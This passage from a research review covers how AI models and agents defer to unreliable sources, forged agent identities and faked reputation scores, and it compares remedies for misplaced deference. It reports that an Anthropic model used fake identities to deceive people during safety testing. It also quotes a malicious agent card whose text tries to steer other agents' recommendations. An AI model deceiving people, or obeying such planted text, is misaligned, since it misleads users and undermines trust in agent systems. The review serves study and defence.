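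The result may not hold for other chatbots. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap was mainly due to the Chinese chatbots often declining to answer, which doesn't show that they accepted the falsehoods.

Deployed chatbots also sometimes repeat what fake news outlets publish. NewsGuard found Microsoft's Copilot citing one of a network of 13 fake news sites to support the false petition figure. An earlier NewsGuard audit, summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, tested leading chatbots on stories from a network of 167 sites posing as local American newspapers and other local outlets. The chatbots repeated the stories in a third of their responses. These audits do not show how much the outlets' names contributed,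 because nobody tested the same stories under other names.

### How a weak claim gains standing

A claim can gain credibility without a forged credential if more respected sources repeat it. In early 2024, a research team invented a disease called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review). Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* notes that the supposed lead author's name translates as "lying loser". Chatbots still began to present the disease as real. One of the researchers, Osmanovic Thunström, had not expected preprints to have so much influence.

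According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on a nursing website, three researchers in India then cited the preprints as legitimate sources in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted their paper. Until the retraction, anyone who searched the literature could have found bixonimania in a genuine journal, which carries more prestige than a preprint.

Checking that the journal is genuine would not have helped, because its authors had not verified every claim they cited. Suppose researchers have verified a fifth of the claims they cite in journal articles, and these are right 90% of the time. The rest are right 60% of the time, like other claims in preprints. A cited claim is then right 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 66% of the time. A reader who assumes that the researchers verified every claim will put the figure at 90%.

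AI agents can act as intermediaries too. *AI也会「以讹传讹」？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes a laboratory study in which one agent spread false statements among five others. The agents exchanged messages, kept private memories, and searched a simulated web. An agent that accepted a statement published a supporting article, which then appeared in the others' search results.

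The ten models accepted at most 9.1% of the statements when asked about them directly. After ten rounds, they accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and on which agents could communicate. GPT-5.5's acceptance rate rose from 2.6% to an average of 50.4%. Some of this increase must come from the first agent's articles, because the direct questions included no supporting evidence. The figures therefore do not isolate the effect of repetition.

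The errors also persisted without their source. In tests with two small models, the researchers stopped the first agent in round five but left its articles and the other agents' memories in place. By round ten, average acceptance had changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points. This agent's influence continued after it stopped, whereas the stubborn agent in the averaging model has to keep taking part to hold its influence. None of the intermediaries had any special standing, so the study shows the effect of repetition and stored text without prestige.

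### Agents that misstate who they are

An agent looking for another agent to do a job often has only that agent's description of itself to go on. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google released in 2025, an organisation publishes an "agent card" listing its agent's name and skills for other agents to read. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) warns that where agents declare their own abilities, a malicious one can imitate a reputable name or claim skills it lacks. The warning is based on an analysis of how the protocols work, not on a count of real cases.

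In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) looked for real cases by probing 36.1 million web domains, and found only 310 valid cards. Two annotators classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card was for a cryptocurrency agent, and its marketing claims included the line "Einstein should be the top recommendation", which is closer to an instruction than to a credential. The annotators judged only the text, so they could have classed a card as benign if it plausibly described skills its agent did not have.

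A publisher can sign a card digitally, which shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. In the formula, a signature can bring q close to 1 but leaves r unchanged, because a genuine company can still exaggerate.

Models vary widely in how well they judge these cards. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards, along with 14 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also nearly half of the benign ones. On 260 deceptive cards written for the study, the detection rates of nine models ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%.

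Reputation scores are meant to reflect other parties' experience with an agent rather than the agent's description of itself. Such second-hand evidence is hard to fake among people, but not among agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains how one agent could register many identities that vouch for one another and look like independent customers. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that an agent's operator needs only computing power to do this, whereas a human fraudster needs willing accomplices.

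Something similar seems to be happening in practice. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a set of public registries where anyone can list or rate an agent. The registries run on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. The study's data end on May 13, 2026.

| Blockchain | Registered agents | Agents with a valid file and a listed service | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviews |
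|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% | 90.6% | 86.8% |

On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. The median cost of raising an agent's score above 90 out of 100 was under six cents.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from a common source. Shared funding suggests that reviewers are dishonest but doesn't prove it, since one company could fund many honest reviewers. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median agent's score by 11.0 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. The study did not establish that the scores led anyone to choose a bad agent or lose money.

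A safety check can also become a misleading credential. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the security firm AIR built a harmless fake "skill", an add-on that extends what an agent can do. Every scanner the firm tried marked it safe, and by the firm's own count the skill reached about 26,000 agents. The scanners' verdict covered only what they had examined, and the skill's behaviour could change afterwards. That count does not show how many agents or users relied on the verdict.

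Agents may also invent identities themselves. CNN's *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model used fake identities to deceive real people during testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

On ordinary websites, the name a visitor gives is already a poor guide to whether it is an AI agent. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes data from the security company Cequence. In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular AI agent, all from attackers trying stolen passwords. That was about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits Cequence counted across five industries, so in its data the name was genuine at most 40% of the time. The sign-in attempts all returned errors, so there is no sign that the name got the attackers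 in. In the same data, a genuine personal agent signed in to a telephone company's site, reviewed bills and added devices to carts while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser.

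## Ways to reduce misplaced deference while keeping useful trust

A model that ignored every source would never fall for a forged credential, but it would never accept a correction either. We therefore need two measures to judge a remedy: how often the model keeps a right answer when others are wrong, and how often it corrects a wrong one after hearing from others. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, call these resistance and utility. If a model working alone is right on a share p of questions, hearing from others changes its accuracy by

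(1 − p) × utility − p × (1 − resistance)

When Song and colleagues trained five small models to imitate correct answers given in the presence of peers, the rate at which the models corrected their mistakes (utility) rose by 6.6 percentage points, but the rate at which they kept their right answers (resistance) fell by 16.3. If the training leaves a model's unaided accuracy unchanged, it produces a net gain in correct answers only when the model is wrong on more than 71% of questions by itself.

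### Removing the names

Anonymization removes names and roles from messages before another model reads them. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested a version that hides from a model which answer is its own. Five copies of a model answered a question separately, and each then read its own earlier answer alongside another copy's. The ordinary prompt introduced the model's own answer as "your most recent opinion" and the other as another agent's. The anonymized prompt called them "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2" and put them in random order.

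The researchers looked at cases where an agent and its peer had given different answers. Conformity is how often the agent then switched to its peer's answer, and obstinacy is how often it kept its own. The two can add up to less than 100% because an agent may choose a third answer. The table gives the results for medical questions.

| Model | Conformity, labelled | Obstinacy, labelled | Conformity, anonymized | Obstinacy, anonymized |
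|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80% | 19% | 51% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 27% | 50% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62% | 38% | 51% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 39% | 39% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 49% | 41% | 48% |

If copies of one model read the same two unsigned answers, they should choose between them in the same way, regardless of who wrote each answer. Conformity and obstinacy should then be about equal on average, as they were in three of the five models. In Llama, the gap between the two reversed instead of closing, which the theory does not predict.

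Choi, Zhu and Li model the effect of the labels by giving an agent points for each possible answer. The agent's chance of giving an answer equals that answer's share of the points, and each opinion it reads adds points to the answer it supports. Suppose an agent has 6 points for its own answer, 3 for its peer's and 1 for the rest. If its own opinion and its peer's each add 1 point, the agent keeps its answer 58% of the time and switches to its peer's 33% of the time. If the peer's opinion instead adds 6 points because it comes from a peer, an agent with the same starting beliefs keeps its answer 41% of the time and switches 53% of the time. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set, the labels shifted agents toward their peers.

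Anonymization did more to help models resist wrong answers than to preserve useful trust. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, it cut switches from a right answer to a wrong one by 64% and corrections by 15%. Yet the accuracy of the group's final vote hardly changed in the three models that Choi, Zhu and Li checked. They offer a proof that anonymization should not be expected to improve accuracy. However, the proof treats messages as votes and assumes that right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones, which does not fit the finding that anonymization reduced corrections less than harmful switches.

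None of these labels carried prestige. The closest test was a debate in which copies of Qwen2.5-7B played different roles. Anonymization reduced conformity to the "doctor" from 52% to 35% and to the "assistant" from 64% to 43%, about a third in each case. But both roles scored about 80% alone, so the doctor's title gave no useful information that anonymization could remove.

Hiding a source's name can make a reader less accurate when the name carries information about reliability. Suppose a reader is right on 80% of two-answer questions and equally confident on all of them. Half the messages it reads come from a source that is right 90% of the time, and half from one that is right 60% of the time. Without names, every message looks 75% reliable, so the reader should keep its own answers and score 80%. With names, it can follow the better source and keep its own answers otherwise, which raises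 its score to 85%.

Complete anonymization can also be hard, because a name may remain elsewhere in the prompt, as the fact-checker's name did in one of Dietrich's tests of TRUST.

### Answering before reading anyone else

Another precaution is to have each agent answer before seeing the others' answers, as the agents in these debates did. This prevents an information cascade from forming among the first answers and shows the experimenter what each agent would have said alone.

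Gong and colleagues found that committing to an answer first did not stop reviewers from copying a wrong draft, so a system that collects independent answers but keeps only the revised ones can lose the evidence it collected. It should store the first answers and count them, or at least compare them with the final ones. If four of five agents first answer Uranus and all five end with Saturn, someone should check why the four switched.

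Counting only first answers also loses the benefit of a stronger partner. Qwen-7B gained 16.9 points by using a stronger partner's input, a gain that a vote among independent Qwens would have missed. One compromise is to accept the first answers when they agree and let the agents exchange evidence when they don't. This saves effort, but it misses errors that all the agents share.

### Agreement is not a track record

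A visible record of past encounters could help an agent decide which peers to trust. KAIROS, a benchmark by Song and colleagues, tests how models use such a record. A model first answers a question alone. It then reads an invented history of a quiz in which its peers agreed with it in anywhere from none to all of the earlier rounds. Finally, it sees the peers' answers to the current question and answers again. The peers may support its first answer or oppose it, sometimes with the wrong option the model finds most plausible.

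The researchers use "trust" to mean how often a peer has agreed with the model in the past, which measures the peer's similarity to the model, not its accuracy. A peer that gives the same answers as the model every time, including its mistakes, gets a perfect score.

| Current situation | Peers had never agreed with the model | Peers had always agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Model was right, peers give a plausible wrong answer: it keeps its answer | 67.5% | 54.0% |
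| Model was right, peers give an implausible wrong answer: it keeps its answer | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Model was wrong, peers give the right answer: it corrects itself | 67.1% | 72.5% |

A peer's history of agreement made the model 5 points more likely to accept a correction and 14 to 22 points more likely to abandon a right answer. Some extra trust is reasonable, since a peer that agrees with a mostly accurate model is probably fairly accurate itself. But a peer that always gives the same answers as the model cannot be more accurate than the model.

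### Learning from peers' past answers

*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent its peers' answers to five earlier questions, without marking which were right. The agent first reads only this history and summarizes how reliable each peer seems. It then receives the summary, a new question and the peers' answers to it.

The separation matters because models that saw everything at once mostly ignored the history. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics with one peer that was always right and one that was always wrong, then swapped the peers' behaviour in the test. Accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, so the model must have been choosing mainly by how the current answers looked. Adding a reward for naming the reliable peer helped in the two-stage version but reduced accuracy when the model saw everything at once, apparently because it learned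 to guess the peer from the current answers.

The main experiments used four peers. In the harder setting, one peer always defended the right answer and the other three argued for wrong ones. The table shows results on 90 general-knowledge questions when the peers gave answers without reasoning.

| Model | Alone | With peers, no history | With a summary of the history | With the summary, when the reliable peer turns wrong |
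|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 70.0% | 70.0% | 85.6% | 62.2% |

Zhou and colleagues present the last column as evidence that the models use the history, but it also shows how much they can lose by doing so. Compared with working alone, Gemini gained 11 points when the trusted peer was right and lost 39 when that peer was wrong. On these figures, the method helps Gemini only if the trusted peer is wrong on fewer than about 22% of questions. GPT-5-mini gained less, but it did no worse than it did alone even when its trusted peer was wrong.

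Gemini's drop looks like misplaced deference. If every level of reliability was equally likely beforehand, a source that gets five answers out of five right has an expected reliability of 6/7, or about 86%. Gemini is right about that often on its own, so it had little reason to give up the answers it was surest of.

Every test also included one reliable peer. An agent told to find the most trustworthy member of a group will name one even if none deserves trust, and these experiments do not show what happens after it does.

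This is close to success bias in people, but the quiz players in Brand and colleagues' experiments could see one another's scores, whereas these agents have to mark the old answers themselves, which works only if they can tell which are correct. On a set of hard science questions, Gemini picked out the reliable peer 92.5% of the time, but Qwen3-8B managed only 40%, where guessing gives 25%, so the models that most need a good peer are the worst at finding one. The system's operator could help by adding the correct results to the history wherever they are known. The record should also come from the same kind of question, since a good river forecaster may be unreliable on fevers.

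### Training a model to treat a label as uninformative

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed the model instead of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-4B on two-option questions that included a line such as "90% of people believe option X is better". The line favoured the right option half the time, so the model could not improve its accuracy by following or opposing it.

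This balance is essential because a model trained only on lines that favoured the wrong option learned to oppose the crowd. It kept its choice 84% of the time when the crowd was wrong, up from 64%, but only 71% of the time when the crowd was right, down from 90%.

The reward was less balanced than the data. A correct answer earned 1 point, plus 0.5 if the crowd was wrong. A wrong answer lost 0.5 points if it followed the crowd and 0.3 if it opposed it. A model whose reasoning favored neither option would average 0.25 points by following the crowd and 0.60 by opposing it. To maximize its reward, a model should side with the crowd only when its reasoning gives the crowd's answer at least a 61% chance of being correct.

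The researchers then tested the model on new subjects, and with claims that experts recommended an option, which it had never seen in training.

| Line added to the question | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 84.4% |
| Crowd favours the wrong option | 70.1% | 83.3% |
| Experts favour the wrong option | 73.1% | 75.6% |
| Crowd favours the right option | 83.8% | 91.9% |
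| Experts favour the right option | 82.5% | 87.9% |

The training nearly eliminated the harm from a wrong crowd, which fell from 6.9 points to 1.1. But the harm from wrong experts, measured against accuracy with no added line, grew from 3.9 points to 8.8. The model got better at the questions overall but no less sensitive to experts. On a set of medical questions, the training did reduce the harm from wrong experts. Accuracy with wrong experts rose from 41.5% to 50.5%, while accuracy with no added line rose only from 74.5% to 76.5%. A false expert endorsement still lowered the trained model's accuracy on those questions by 26 points.

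Wang and colleagues also checked whether the training had made the model too sceptical. With a correct expert endorsement, accuracy rose from 84.67% before training to 89.33% after it. Without an endorsement, it was 77.33% before and 76.67% after. The model therefore still accepted correct authority, which is what the second measure asks for. (The percentages would fit a test of 150 questions, in which the rise amounts to seven answers.)

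The researchers take this as a sign that the model verifies claims instead of rejecting authority. But verifying claims should also have made the model more accurate when there was no endorsement, and in this test it did not. A simpler explanation is that the model relied on experts more than before, which is an improvement only if experts are usually right. The growing benefit from experts is a step backwards by the researchers' definition of independence, under which an endorsement should make no difference to the answer.

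Kumar and Chopra sharply reduced agreement with a wrong source in three models by removing an activation direction. But they did not test whether the models could still benefit from a correct source, so we can't compare the two methods on useful trust.

Training models to imitate independent reasoning seems to help less than rewarding them for correct answers. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to copy examples of independent reasoning, 89% of its sampled responses contained phrases about thinking independently, but only 12% worked through the problem. In the KAIROS experiments, rewarding correct answers improved utility while keeping resistance within about a point of the original models'. The first version of the KAIROS paper reported an overall loss of robustness, but the final version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), reports that carefully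 configured training improved robustness for some models.

Training a model to ignore a source's label makes sense only if the label doesn't predict whether the source is right. To teach useful trust, developers could vary how reliable the labelled sources are and include each source's track record in the prompt. The model would then get the most reward by relying on sources with good records and ignoring names that don't predict accuracy.

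### Proving who spoke

A digital signature can prove who sent a message, but not that the message is true. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) similarly distinguishes security, which concerns whether somebody has compromised an agent, from trust, which concerns whether an uncompromised agent is competent. An agent that controls a building's heating could sign every message correctly and still misread the thermometer.

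Signatures are useful because they let an agent build a record under one name. Its reputation then gives it a reason to behave well, provided it cannot easily discard the name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that AI agents may not meet this condition, because their public identities need not be tied to an accountable person or company. If an agent can easily take a new identity, damage to its reputation may not be permanent.

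Suppose an agent with a good reputation earns $10 a job, a newcomer earns $6, and it takes 20 jobs to build a good reputation. Starting again costs the agent $80 in lost income, plus the price of a new identity. Any fraud that brings in more than this is profitable. If the agent can also buy a good score for a few cents, as on the registries that Xiong and colleagues studied, it avoids most of the $80 loss.

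Even when an agent is honest, its operator may replace the underlying model while keeping the name, and the agent's past record may then be of little use in predicting how the new model will behave.

One response is to attach an agent's record to something harder to replace than its name. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) calls for a verifiable link between an agent's code, its user and whoever is responsible for it, and notes that existing work has not fully provided one. With such a link, a company that dropped an agent's name to escape a bad record would still carry that record over to its next agent. But honest newcomers without a known backer would find it harder to get work.

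Another approach is to base reputation on verified evidence. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes a separate reputation for each kind of work, so an agent might have a good record for writing patches and none for security audits. Buying praise would no longer be enough, because each rating would need a completed and checked task behind it. The design is for software projects, and it does not settle how a new agent gets its first jobs or how cheats would adapt. Xiong and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from their data. They expect similar problems in any open registry that requires neither verifiable evidence nor a robust way of combining ratings.

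These replies weaken the argument without refuting it. A record of checked work can show that an agent has been competent, but it deters fraud only if the agent, or someone responsible for it, has something to lose.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company's models should behave, gives tool results, quoted text and attached files no authority by default. If a web page contains an instruction, the model should treat it as information about the page. The rule covers only instructions, so the model still has to judge which claims to believe.

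Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar rule about instructions and adds guidance on belief. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, but should be sceptical of low-quality websites. Anthropic also asks Claude to treat other agents much as it would colleagues, extending reasonable good faith while staying somewhat guarded, and adjusting as it sees how they behave. If an agent without the power to approve something passes on an approval, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved it.

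This guidance agrees with the theory because it bases trust on the kind of source and on conduct rather than on a claimed title. But to follow it, a model has to recognize a low-quality website before it can discount one, and most of the models in Ashkinaze and colleagues' tests barely did so when revising their answers.

### A fair comparison

The experiments on these remedies used different models, questions and sources, so their results do not show which remedies work better. A fair test would apply every remedy to the same models and questions, with sources whose reliability the experimenters control.

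Suppose a model answers questions that each have two possible answers, and it is 80% sure of each answer and right 80% of the time. A third of the claims it reads come from a source that is right 90% of the time, a third from one that is right 70% of the time, and a third from one that is right half the time. Experimenters could test the model with prestigious labels on the best source, with labels assigned at random, and with the best source suddenly becoming no better than chance.

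| Strategy | Labels match reliability | Labels are random | Best source fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every source | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Follow every source | 70% | 70% | 57% |
| Follow only the most prestigious label | 83% | 77% | 70% |
| Follow only the source with the best past record | 83% | 83% | 70% |

*Expected accuracy. In the last column, the record has not yet caught up with the failure.*

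A test with only one of these conditions could make almost any remedy look good. Anonymization would look harmless when labels are random but harmful when they are accurate. Track records would look ideal until the trusted source failed. Experimenters should therefore report how often models resist incorrect claims and accept correct ones in each condition, along with the accuracy that a perfect Bayesian reader would achieve.

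Tests of these remedies would also need to vary the model's confidence and measure how often it changes its answer when asked to reconsider alone. Trained models should be tested on labels and subjects that did not appear in their training. Each remedy should get the same computing budget, because a two-stage method or a long debate gives a model more chances to think.

The test would need roughly 1,000 separate questions in each condition to reliably detect a five-point difference when accuracy is around 80%, compared with the 90 and 40 in Zhou and colleagues' test sets. Some tasks should also let the model check a claim with a tool and then act on it, so that the experimenters can see whether a remedy makes the model check more often and whether a wrong belief leads to a wrong action.
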